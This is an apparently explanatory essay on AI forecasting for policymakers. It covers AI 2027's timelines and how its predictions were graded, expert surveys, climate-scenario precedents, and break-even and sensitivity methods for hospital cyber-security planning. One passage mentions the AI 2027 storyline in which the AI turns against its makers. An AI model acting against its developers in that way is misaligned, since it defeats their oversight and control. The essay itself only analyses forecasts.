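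Lifland's argument is a decent reason to expect acceleration at some point, but it doesn't show when, and he told AXRP that setting the shape of the curve is very hard. Later measurements haven't settled the shape either. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months in November 2026 matches the accelerating curve after two doublings, but it is also almost the same as the 3.5 months METR had already found for 2024 onward, so a steady trend at the recent rate explains it just as well. The forecast is best treated as the judgement of well-informed people who had worked through the arithmetic, and titotal was right that its presentation made it look like more than that.

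### FutureSearch moves closer

In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch calls the second method clever and endorses it. It still forecast a later date because it expected research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and government intervention to slow progress.

A year later, FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) moved its forecast from 2032 to 2031. The company was struck by how much of the story had come true. In the story, OpenBrain's agents become good hackers as a side effect of learning to program. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its Mythos model had found thousands of serious software flaws, and that this ability had emerged from general improvements in coding and reasoning. Anthropic then restricted the model to about 40 organisations, much as OpenBrain keeps its best model to itself.

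Other parallels are looser. In the story, the company sidelines staff who sympathise with AI safety in May 2027. In reality, the US defence secretary declared all of Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February 2026, and a judge blocked him. Anyone who looks for resemblances in a long story will find some, and FutureSearch admits that it can't measure how many details were right. It does mention one large absence, China. A shift of one year seems about right for evidence of this kind.

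### Why 2027 was the likeliest year but not the median

The median is the date by which an event has a 50 per cent chance of having happened, and the mode is the single most likely year. They differ when a distribution is skewed, as forecasts of new technology usually are, because an event can be decades late but can't happen before today. An invented forecast shows the effect:

| Year | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031–35 | Later or never |
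|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 5% | 20% | 15% | 12% | 10% | 20% (4% a year) | 18% |
| Running total | 5% | 25% | 40% | 52% | 62% | 82% | 100% |

The mode, or single most likely year, is 2027, but there is only a one in four chance that the event will have happened by the end of that year. The cumulative probability passes 50 per cent in 2029, which is the median. If the forecaster makes every date a year later, the mode becomes 2028 and the median 2030. A journalist who compares the old mode with the new median will report a delay of three years instead of one.

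In the winter of 2025–26, the *Guardian* ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* carried similar stories. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) objects that all four compared the most likely year from the old forecast with an output of the new model. The newspapers also mistook that output for Kokotajlo's view, although the website was using Lifland's settings.

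The newspapers' mistake was partly understandable, because the project had put the mode in its title and, as it admits, hadn't reported its old medians or its new modes prominently. The newspapers were also right that the forecasts had moved later. Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as top experts at almost every mental task, moved from 2028 in April 2025 to the end of 2030 in January 2026. Lifland's moved from 2031 to the start of 2035. Both delays are substantial, but neither man had ever been confident that AGI would arrive in 2027.

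### The authors mark their own work

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) compares the story's predictions for 2025 with what happened, and concludes that progress on the measurable ones was running at about 65 per cent of the story's pace. At that rate, a development that takes ten months in the story would take a little over 15.

AI 2027 predicted that OpenAI's annual revenue would reach $18 billion, and the real figure was about $20 billion. Computing power grew mostly on the schedule it predicted. Its authors also judged most of their descriptive predictions to be on pace, such as agents that are impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice, though they conceded that some of these predictions had been easy.

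AI 2027 predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but the best model got 74.5. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October, not in June as predicted. AI also sped up research less than expected. The scenario put its fictional company OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the real lead was two months at most. That error matters for policy because a company with a nine-month lead can pause without losing its lead, while one with a two-week lead probably can't.

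The 65 per cent depends on how the predictions are grouped. Seven of the 15 were about computing power. The team averaged within each category and then across categories, which gave between 58 and 66 per cent. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84. Suppose progress on the seven computing predictions is at 90 per cent of the expected pace, and progress on the other eight, in four categories of two, is at 50 per cent. Counting every prediction equally gives 69 per cent, while counting every category equally gives 58. The team's choice is sensible because the seven computing predictions are far from independent tests. It also makes the forecast look less accurate than a direct average would.

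The grade for a single measure could depend on which version of the forecast was used. METR's time horizon was running at 1.04 times the pace of a typical path from the team's original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the faulty graph. Anyone who had seen only the graph would have concluded that AI was well behind schedule.

In August 2026 the team raised its overall estimate to about 75 per cent, with a range of roughly 70 to 90 depending on what it counted. Some of the rise came from dropping older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, from the test. There were also new misses. The Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects as it does in the story, and surveys showed much less public attention to AI than the team had predicted, which the team called its biggest error.

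The authors graded their own predictions. They chose the measures and how to average them, and had to estimate some outcomes, such as the size of secret training runs. They also published a spreadsheet of every prediction, which makes their choices easier to check. Johannes Haus, a consultant who broke the story into 66 testable hypotheses, had independently put real progress at about 70 per cent until a few weeks before December 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a review in *MIT Technology Review*. The review found the story largely right about revenue, data centres, coding and hacking, but weaker on how AI would affect society, which matters more to a health ministry.

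AI 2027 predicted faster progress than occurred, which was an unusual mistake. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters, AI researchers and the public had all underestimated the pace of progress.

### Back to 2027

The forecast dates began moving earlier again soon after newspapers reported the delay. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April 2026 Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is the point at which a company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI to program. Time horizons were doubling faster than the team had assumed, and Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo.

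The largest change in the forecasts came on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it entirely than employ the world's best human team without AI. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest of the group, had given it a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. The team also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

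The AI 2027 team relied mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. From this, the team calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which would put the world five months ahead of the scenario. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the team's model had put the chance of such a large speed-up below 4 per cent.

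A minister should be careful with this forecast. METR said it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence from that assessment. The team wrote its update in a hurry and warned of possible errors. Other measures suggest slower progress. The original model implied that AI would have an 80 per cent time horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026. METR's figure for November was a 50 per cent time horizon of 27 hours, which looks well short of that, although METR's new tasks are harder.

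The ministry could not have rewritten a hospital security plan every time these medians moved. The order of events in the story has held up better than the dates, at least for the part that can be checked. Coding improved first, hacking ability improved with it, and companies then began to hold back their strongest models. A ministry can prepare for events in that order without settling on a year.

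### AI 2040: what should happen

The next storyline from the AI Futures Project, *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, has a different purpose. It describes a world in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, open all AI research to inspection and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In their launch post, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call the plan a recommendation for what should happen, not a prediction of what will.

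The distinction only partly holds, because the authors do predict the plan's effects. They don't expect governments to make the agreement, but they do expect the consequences they describe if it is made. Nobody can score that conditional forecast unless governments make the agreement.

The authors wrote the plan as a story because they think most AI policies prove unworkable when someone tries to write a detailed, plausible account of their success. This is a good test of a policy, but an author who advocates the policy can always make the politicians more cooperative than real ones are. One reader, Tóth Csaba, complained below the launch post that the story assumes political leaders will have accepted the AI safety community's view of the problem by 2028. He also asked why the US government never takes over the AI companies. The dates also became outdated quickly. Four months after publishing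 a story with an agreement in 2029, the same team was forecasting superhuman AI researchers for 2027.

### One story or several

Newsroom America reports that Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, called *AI 2027* "a work of fiction, not a work of science". It is fiction, but it contains enough dates and figures for Haus to extract 66 hypotheses from it. Nobody could do that with a scenario claiming only that AI "could transform the economy by 2030". The authors also learned something from writing in detail when they failed to produce a believable long slowdown. A ministry might discover the hospitals' shared contractor in the same way.

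The drawback of a vivid story is that it can make readers overlook other possibilities, regardless of how likely it is. The team worried about this, and Lifland says they added the second ending partly so that people wouldn't think them more confident than they were. But the two endings share everything up to the committee's vote. In both, AI research speeds up sharply in 2027, the AI turns against its makers and China is a few months behind. The story can therefore help a minister consider what to do after either result of the vote, but not what to do if progress stalls, or if five companies reach the same point in the same month and there is no single committee to hold a vote.

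Kokotajlo and colleagues encouraged people to write competing scenarios and planned to award thousands of dollars in prizes for the best. If these scenarios had equally definite dates, readers could see where they differ and which one best matches events. Hospitals would still be a minor detail in most of them, so the ministry would probably have to write its own.

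## Should scenarios be given probabilities?

Two of the UK's five scenarios for 2030 have different implications for hospital security. In Slow Burn, defenders mostly keep pace with attackers, so the existing security plan might be enough, but in Take-Off it almost certainly wouldn't be. A health minister with one budget would want to know which scenario is more likely, but the Government Office for Science places that question outside the scope of its report.

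Deep uncertainty is one reason for leaving out probabilities. Another is that it is hard to assign a probability to a whole future. The chance that 2030 will match Take-Off, or any of the other four stories, in every detail is practically zero, so a useful number would have to be the chance that the world will look more like one story than like the others. Even that is hard to judge if the real future combines elements of several stories, as the authors expect. They also wrote the stories to make officials question their assumptions, and a department that saw "5 per cent" beside Take-Off could feel justified in ignoring it.

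Readers who are given no probabilities will supply their own. A ministry that spends nothing on preparing for Take-Off is acting as if Take-Off were very unlikely, even if no one there has said so. Treating every scenario as equally likely doesn't solve the problem, because the probabilities then depend on how the scenarios are grouped. If the five scenarios are equally likely, Take-Off has a 20 per cent chance. But the document that describes them also sorts them into three paths for AI capability, with Take-Off alone on the third. If the three paths are equally likely, Take-Off has a 33 per cent chance.

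Convergence Analysis, a research group, wants people in AI policy to use scenarios because forecasts of AI have been unreliable. But it concedes that someone has to judge which scenarios are more likely when a strategy works in some and fails in others. Ideally a strategy would work in every scenario, but most don't.

### The emissions scenarios

Climate scientists argued a generation earlier about whether to give scenarios probabilities. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100. The team, led by Nebojsa Nakicenovic and including Arnulf Grübler, gave none of them a probability. For its next assessment, the IPCC fed the emissions into climate models and projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8 °C between 1990 and 2100.

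Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford, objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001). Someone planning a sea wall needs to know whether 5.8 °C is a serious prospect or a remote extreme. If the experts wouldn't say, he argued, users would guess, and their guesses would be worse. He also showed that equal weights give different answers depending on which scenarios and climate models an analyst combines. For example, suppose three emissions paths and three climate models produce this warming (the numbers are invented):

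| | Cool model | Middle model | Hot model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low emissions** | 1.5 °C | 2 °C | 3 °C |
| **Middle emissions** | 2 °C | 3 °C | 4 °C |
| **High emissions** | 3 °C | 4 °C | 5.5 °C |

Three of the nine cells, or 33 per cent, are above 3.5 °C. If an analyst uses only the extreme paths and models, four corner cells remain, and one of them, or 25 per cent, is above 3.5 °C.

Others assigned probabilities to the emissions scenarios, as Schneider had expected. Within months, Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper published a paper in *Science* that treated them as equally likely and gave a 90 per cent range of 1.7 to 4.9 °C for warming.

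Replying to Schneider in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001), Grübler and Nakicenovic argued that natural scientists get probabilities from repeated measurements, but future emissions depend on choices that people haven't made yet. Governments might even respond to a frightening projection by passing laws that keep it from coming true. They feared that policymakers would mistake expert opinion for knowledge and stop taking the uncertainty seriously.

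Their first point doesn't answer Schneider, because he was asking for degrees of belief, which don't need repeated trials. Their point about choices is better, but it is a reason to state a probability's assumptions rather than withhold the probability. The IPCC's scenarios already assumed no new climate policy, much as the UK's AI scenarios assume no UK policy. Experts could have estimated how likely each level of emissions was if governments introduced no new climate policy.

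### How a high-end case became "business as usual"

Around 2011, climate researchers adopted a set of four pathways, again without probabilities. The highest was RCP8.5, named after the extra 8.5 watts of heating per square metre it reaches in 2100. Its developers drew it from the upper end of published scenarios that assumed no climate policy. Because of this assumption, many researchers and journalists took it for the world's current course and called it "business as usual".

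Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters criticized the use of "business as usual" to describe RCP8.5, a high-emissions scenario, in *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020). Reaching RCP8.5 would generally take a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100, requiring more coal than some estimates of what is recoverable. They thought existing policies pointed to about 3 °C of warming. They accepted continued use of RCP8.5 but wanted it labeled as an unlikely worst case, and they wanted likelihoods attached to the other pathways too.

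Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy replied in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO₂ emissions* (2020) that the pathway's total emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1 per cent of the real total. Hausfather and Peters answered that the match depended on emissions from land use, and that fossil fuel emissions were falling behind the pathway. Other defenders of RCP8.5 pointed out that lower emissions could still cause very high warming if the climate is more sensitive than expected or if warming soils release more carbon. That is a good reason to study extreme warming, but it doesn't make the pathway's coal use more plausible. In its 2021 assessment the IPCC still declined to rate the likelihood of individual scenarios, though it noted that recent changes in the energy sector had made very high emissions look unlikely.

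The label "business as usual" led people to treat RCP8.5 as the most likely future, though nobody had decided that it was, and most users didn't notice for years. The OECD's AI scenarios could mislead in the opposite direction. In the scenario where progress "continues", AI time horizons double only about half as fast as in METR's latest measurements, so a minister who takes "continues" to mean business as usual will plan for slower progress than they should.

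### Asking a panel

Probabilities for AI scenarios come almost entirely from asking people. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, runs the largest regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). According to the institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the panel has more than 300 experts from computer science, economics, the AI industry and policy research, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the US public.

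The panel's best-known result shows how easily a scenario's probability can be misreported. FRI first reported that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 and a 28 per cent chance of slow progress. Readers noticed that the experts had instead estimated what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose each description as the best match for events.

FRI asked experts what share of the panel would choose "rapid" to describe AI progress in a 2030 vote, so that it could score their forecasts against the result. Suppose one expert gives rapid progress a 20 per cent chance, and expects 90 per cent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10 per cent if it doesn't. Her best answer is 26 per cent (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1). A colleague who is sure that progress won't be rapid, but expects 26 per cent of the panel to choose "rapid" anyway, gives the same answer.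 Nobody can therefore turn FRI's 23 per cent back into a probability of rapid progress, and FRI has corrected its wording.

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked for probabilities for three scenarios, as reported in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and does years of research in months or days.

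| Average probability | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69 economists | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| 38 superforecasters | 45% | 42% | 13% |
| 401 members of the public | 41% | 41% | 18% |

The 52 AI specialists in the survey also thought rapid progress the least likely of the three. Although the groups agreed on this, there was a lot of disagreement within them. Among the AI specialists, the middle half of the probabilities given for slow progress ranged from about 17 to 60 per cent. Only 121 of the 4,866 experts the team contacted took part, and they spent about eight hours each on the survey. The team adjusted the economists' results for experience and region, but it couldn't adjust for how much an interest in AI influenced who took part.

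The probabilities may also be out of date. METR's 27-hour time horizon suggests that AI is already close to what the slow scenario describes for programming, four years early, although METR's tasks are tidier than most freelance work.

Knowing the correct probability of each scenario would leave most of the economic disagreement unresolved. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree about the long-run economy mainly because they expect different effects from highly capable AI, and much less because they disagree about how soon it will arrive. When asked to assume the rapid scenario, economists forecast growth of 3.5 per cent a year around 2050, while AI specialists forecast 5.3 per cent.

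### Probabilities with an "if"

A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome if some stated condition holds. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, used conditional forecasts to study whether AI could make a human-caused epidemic more likely. They asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity, along with 22 top general forecasters, about the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. These are the specialists' median answers:

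| Condition | Chance in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with two safeguards in place | 0.4% |

The safeguards are protections against misuse built into the AI models and a legal duty on companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders. In that scenario, they cut the risk by 0.85 percentage points. Multiplying that reduction by at least 100,000 deaths gives at least 850 expected deaths avoided in the year, which a government can weigh against the cost of screening.

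People can also use a conditional forecast to work out how far to change their minds when the condition comes true. Someone who puts the overall risk at 0.3 per cent, but at 1.5 per cent if AI passes the virology test, can't consistently give AI more than a one in five chance of passing in time (0.3 ÷ 1.5 = 0.2). Most participants expected AI to pass after 2030, but according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 model had passed by April 2025. On their own figures, the specialists should then have raised their estimate about fivefold. The influenza condition was much further from being met, at least in mid-2025, when few novices in the trial by Hong and colleagues finished the core tasks. A minister should therefore check which conditions have come true before quoting any of these numbers.

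The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 that collected forecasts for different scenarios of AI progress. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2 per cent if progress to 2030 is slow, and 10 per cent if it is rapid. For losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025, the forecasts for 2031 were $46 billion with slow progress and $70 billion with rapid progress. The catastrophe forecast is thus five times higher in the rapid scenario, but the cybercrime forecast is only about 50 per cent higher, so a minister planning hospital security can do much of the work without knowing which scenario is right.

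If a government attached probabilities only to the harms of rapid AI progress, its assessment would leave out the benefits. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, experts expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if progress is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow.

### The June 2026 timelines

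A headline date can also depend on a condition that is easy to miss. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median date of 2050 for AGI, while superforecasters said 2047. FRI defined AGI as AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the tasks, for no more than five times the cost. In the survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May, FRI first asked how likely it was that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median answer was 80 per cent, and the 2050 date applies only if that happens.

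So these experts give AGI roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), not 50. For an overall chance of 50 per cent, the conditional probability has to reach 62.5 per cent. Since the experts' conditional forecast reaches 75 per cent in 2065, that happens in the late 2050s. (This is approximate, because it combines medians from different questions.)

FRI also compared 264 experts' and superforecasters' answers to a question about AI's impact on society with their answers from nine months earlier. On a ten-point scale, the experts' average rose by 0.2 points and the superforecasters' by 0.39. The *AI 2027* team's November forecasts are decades earlier than those of FRI's respondents. The definitions differ, and the team had seen six more months of progress, but neither can explain so large a gap. A minister's plans will be quite different depending on which group's probabilities they use.

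### MIT's 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 24 AI risks by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts estimated the probabilities of risks in their own fields. They judged 18 of the 24 risks at least 10 per cent likely to have catastrophic results by 2030 if organisations carry on as they are. Their estimates were 21.5 per cent for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21 per cent for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks. Both fell to about 12 per cent when the experts assumed "pragmatic" safeguards.

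These numbers look far higher than FRI's. In FRI's survey, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08 per cent if progress is slow and 1 per cent if it is rapid. Much of the gap comes from the definitions. FRI defines a catastrophe as an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity, or some 800 million people. The MIT study's threshold is a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or a civilisation-scale harm to something like democracy or privacy. The financial threshold is not high if losses can add up over several years. FRI's experts expect Americans to report more than $100 billion in cybercrime losses between 2026 and 2029, even if AI progress is slow.

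Adding up the probabilities of the 18 risks would be a mistake. Suppose each had a 10 per cent chance. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 per cent if the risks were independent (1 − 0.9¹⁸), but 10 per cent if one cause would trigger all of them together. Saeri and colleagues didn't estimate the overlap, and they warn readers not to infer a combined figure.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the summary on the project's website, argues that a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe in five years would be intolerable under most established frameworks for managing risk. That may be true of a well-tested probability for a defined accident, but the paper describes its figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies, and uses 10 per cent only as a convenient level for comparison. The figures show which risks worry specialists most, but they are weak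 evidence that a particular risk has crossed a legal or engineering limit.

### Narayanan and Kapoor

Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should ignore estimates of the probability of human extinction by AI. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing in the past resembles human extinction by AI. The second is to calculate from a reliable theory, as astronomers can for asteroid impacts, but nobody has such a theory for AI. That leaves personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

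Judgements of probability vary. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 per cent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too small to see on a chart of the results. Months of paid debate barely changed anyone's mind. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate on 38 short-term questions, so their track records don't show which group to believe.

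Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that nobody could detect a habit of exaggerating tiny risks. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true chance of every event, and another who knows it too but never goes below 1 per cent. On an ordinary mix of questions, it would take about a hundred million of them to show that the first is better, even with the more sensitive of two common scoring rules. But an ordinary mix contains very few rare events, and a tester who asked only about rare events would catch the second forecaster far sooner. If he gives 1 per cent to each of 500 unrelated events and none of them happens, he is very probably exaggerating. Even so, no test can show whether someone who is good at judging rare floods is also good at judging extinction by AI.

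Their political argument, which doesn't depend on statistics, is that a government owes people an explanation when it restricts what they may do, and that a panel's estimate of 3 per cent isn't an explanation. They give the example of a ban on releasing open AI models, which would disadvantage the people who use them.

*P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), an episode of the podcast Doom Debates, accused Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning, in which a probability expresses a degree of belief. The criticism mostly doesn't address their argument, because they accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events and object only to using estimates of AI existential risk in policy. Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting platform Metaculus, disputes that objection in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. She argues that probabilities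 for rare or unprecedented events can be useful to policymakers.

Two readers made sharper points in comments below the essay. One observed that the uncertainty also applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, which is hard to know if nobody can estimate the risk. The other asked what forecasters assume people will do about the risk. A large asteroid on course for Earth is less dangerous if someone will try to deflect it, but an estimate that already includes the attempt can't help anyone decide whether to make it. For AI, it is hard to imagine a world without safety efforts, since companies have to make their products do what customers want. The MIT study has the same problem, because it described its safeguards in a single sentence, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have pictured different policies.

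Narayanan and Kapoor objected to some forecasts, but they thought those of AI milestones and economic effects could help governments. They wanted policies that would work across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. By 2026 they were describing AI as transformative and expecting rapid improvement. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that superintelligence will follow. They expect people and organisations to set the pace of AI's effects, and call society's resilience the most neglected defence. Resilience fits Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier advice, because a hospital that can recover quickly is better off whether the chance of disaster is 12 per cent or nearly zero.

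### Where does the plan fail?

In robust decision making, the method Lempert describes, analysts start with a policy, find the conditions in which it fails, and only then ask how likely those conditions are. More often, analysts agree on the probabilities first and then look for the best policy.

Suppose three hospital regions share an emergency contractor that needs four days to restore a region's computers and can work on only one region at a time. The ministry's plan fails if any region is offline for more than a week. The analysts run the plan through thousands of combinations of factors such as the attackers' skill, the number of regions hit in the same week and the quality of the backups. A computer then searches for a simple description that fits most of the failures and few of the successes. It finds that the plan fails whenever attackers hit two or more regions in the same week,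 because the second region is offline for eight days.

The minister now needs to know how likely two regions are to go down together, rather than how likely Take-Off is. People who understand the regions' shared software can say something useful about that. One remedy from the search is to add a second contractor. The plan would then survive an attack on two regions, though it would still fail if all three went down.

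Researchers at RAND tested the long-term plan of the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water agency in southern California, against hundreds of futures. They found that the plan did badly when a drier climate coincided with less water from outside the region and less rain soaking into the ground. The agency could then consider which investments to make at once and which to postpone until there were signs of trouble.

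If a plan fails in 300 runs out of 1,000, that doesn't mean it has a 30 per cent chance of failing, because the analysts chose which futures to run. They will also miss any failure that their model can't produce. If they had left out the shared contractor, for example, the plan would have passed.

### The break-even probability

Once the ministry knows how its plan fails, it can work out how likely the failure has to be before a remedy is worth buying. Suppose a second contractor costs £10 million for five years and would avert a loss of £200 million if two regions went down together in that time. The break-even probability is the cost divided by the loss averted:

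10 / 200 = 0.05, or 5 per cent

| Chance of the double outage | Expected saving | Saving minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | £2m | −£8m |
| 5% | £10m | £0 |
| 10% | £20m | £10m |
| 40% | £80m | £70m |

If one adviser puts a scenario's probability at 1 per cent and another at 10, the ministry has to find out who is closer, because 1 per cent is a reason to refuse the contract and 10 per cent is a reason to sign it. If they say 10 and 40 per cent, both should advise the minister to sign, so she can stop paying for studies of which estimate is closer.

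The break-even point depends on the other estimates. If the second contractor would prevent only half of the loss, it rises to 10 per cent, and the adviser who estimates 10 per cent has no clear recommendation. If the contractor also saves £4 million in ordinary breakdowns, the net cost falls to £6 million and the break-even point to 3 per cent. A measure that pays for itself in ordinary years, as tested backups might, can be justified without estimating the probability of an AI attack. Narayanan and Kapoor favour this sort of policy.

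The difference between 10 and 40 per cent can also matter when the ministry can afford only one project. If a flood barrier at the same price would save £40 million after costs, the barrier is the better choice at 10 per cent and the contractor is the better choice at 40.

When a safeguard makes a disaster less likely without ruling it out, the *reduction* in probability is the figure to compare with the break-even point. Suppose a safeguard also costs £10 million and the disaster would again cost £200 million. Cutting the chance from 21 to 12 per cent, as the MIT panel expected for weapons and cyberattacks, is worth £18 million, which is more than the safeguard costs. Cutting it only to 18 per cent is worth £6 million, so the safeguard isn't worth its cost, even though the remaining risk is high.

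A break-even calculation doesn't help with the very largest losses. If a policy costs £10 million and would avert a loss of £1 trillion, it breaks even when the chance of that loss is one in 100,000. To use that figure, a minister would have to know whether the true chance is nearer one in 10,000 or one in a million, which no panel can tell her.

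## How can a scenario be validated before the event?

Insurers can check a model of flood risk against decades of flood records, but a health ministry has no such record of AI-assisted attacks that close several hospital regions at once. Jackson and colleagues describe this difficulty in their account of a workshop of 22 experts on AI risk modelling. Nobody can show that a model of a catastrophe is accurate until catastrophes have happened, yet the model is meant to help prevent them. Successful prevention makes the problem worse, because if the minister hires a second contractor and no region then stays offline for long, the record will look the same as if the danger had been imaginary.

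The experts found no way to fully validate a scenario before the event, but they suggested partial checks. Jackson and colleagues argue that a risk model only has to give people enough information to make reasonable decisions, even if it doesn't predict the future perfectly.

### Four separate tests

People who call a scenario "validated" may mean that it is consistent, that it fits present evidence, that it belongs to a set covering the range of outcomes, or that it helps someone decide. A scenario can pass any one of these tests and fail the others.

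Consistency is the easiest quality to check, with tables like those used to develop contrasting scenarios. Passing this check shows that the events in a scenario could happen together, but not that they are likely to.

A scenario fits present evidence if it starts from the world as it is. A scenario in which AI agents can't finish an hour's programming work in 2026 fails this test. But many different futures fit the same evidence, and titotal showed this by drawing six very different curves through METR's results. Passing the test therefore does little to single out one future.

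Coverage applies to a set of scenarios as a whole. No one can confirm that a set covers the real outcome until that outcome occurs, although it may become clear earlier that it doesn't. A set can also cover the outcome but be too wide to be useful. For example, the claim that hospitals will suffer between zero and a million attacks in 2030 is almost certain to be correct, but no one could plan with it.

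A scenario's usefulness depends on the decision it informs. The shared contractor scenario is useful even if no criminal ever uses AI to attack a hospital, because an ordinary power failure could expose the same weakness. Its usefulness is therefore not evidence that such an attack will happen.

### Sensitivity analysis

In a sensitivity analysis, analysts change a model's inputs to see how much the result changes. Suppose the ministry estimates the yearly harm from attacks on hospitals by multiplying four invented numbers: 50 attacks, a 10 per cent chance that the attackers get in, a 20 per cent chance that the backups then fail, and a cost of £10 million for each long outage. The result is £10 million a year. A monitoring service would halve the harm for £3.5 million a year, so it is worth buying if the harm is above £7 million a year. The analysts then set each input in turn to its lowest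 and highest plausible values, leaving the others unchanged.

| Input | Plausible range | Yearly harm | Is the service worth buying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks a year | 40 to 60 | £8m to £12m | yes, throughout |
| Chance of getting in | 5% to 20% | £5m to £20m | depends |
| Chance that backups fail | 2% to 60% | £1m to £30m | depends |
| Cost of a long outage | £8m to £15m | £8m to £15m | yes, throughout |

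On these numbers, the ministry would gain little from a better count of attacks and much more from finding out how often backups fail. But changing one input at a time can mislead. With 40 attacks and a cost of £8 million, the harm is £6.4 million and the service isn't worth its price, although neither change alone would reverse the decision.

Jackson and colleagues also suggest checking whether the inputs keep the same order of importance when different experts supply the numbers. Analysts can rank the inputs by Shapley value, which is each input's share of a change in the total, calculated by averaging its effect over every order in which the inputs could change. If backups rank first with every expert's figures, that result doesn't depend on one person's guesses, though the experts could all be wrong about backups. Varying these four inputs also wouldn't reveal the shared contractor, because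 the model leaves it out.

### Backtesting

Analysts backtest a model by giving it only the information available at some past date and comparing its output with what happened next. The ministry could enter the figures for 2020 and see whether the model roughly reproduces the outages of 2021 to 2025. Experts at the workshop warned that sources disagree widely about the damage from past attacks, and that standard databases of software flaws don't usually record whether AI played a part. A good match would also prove little if the builders had adjusted the model to fit those same years.

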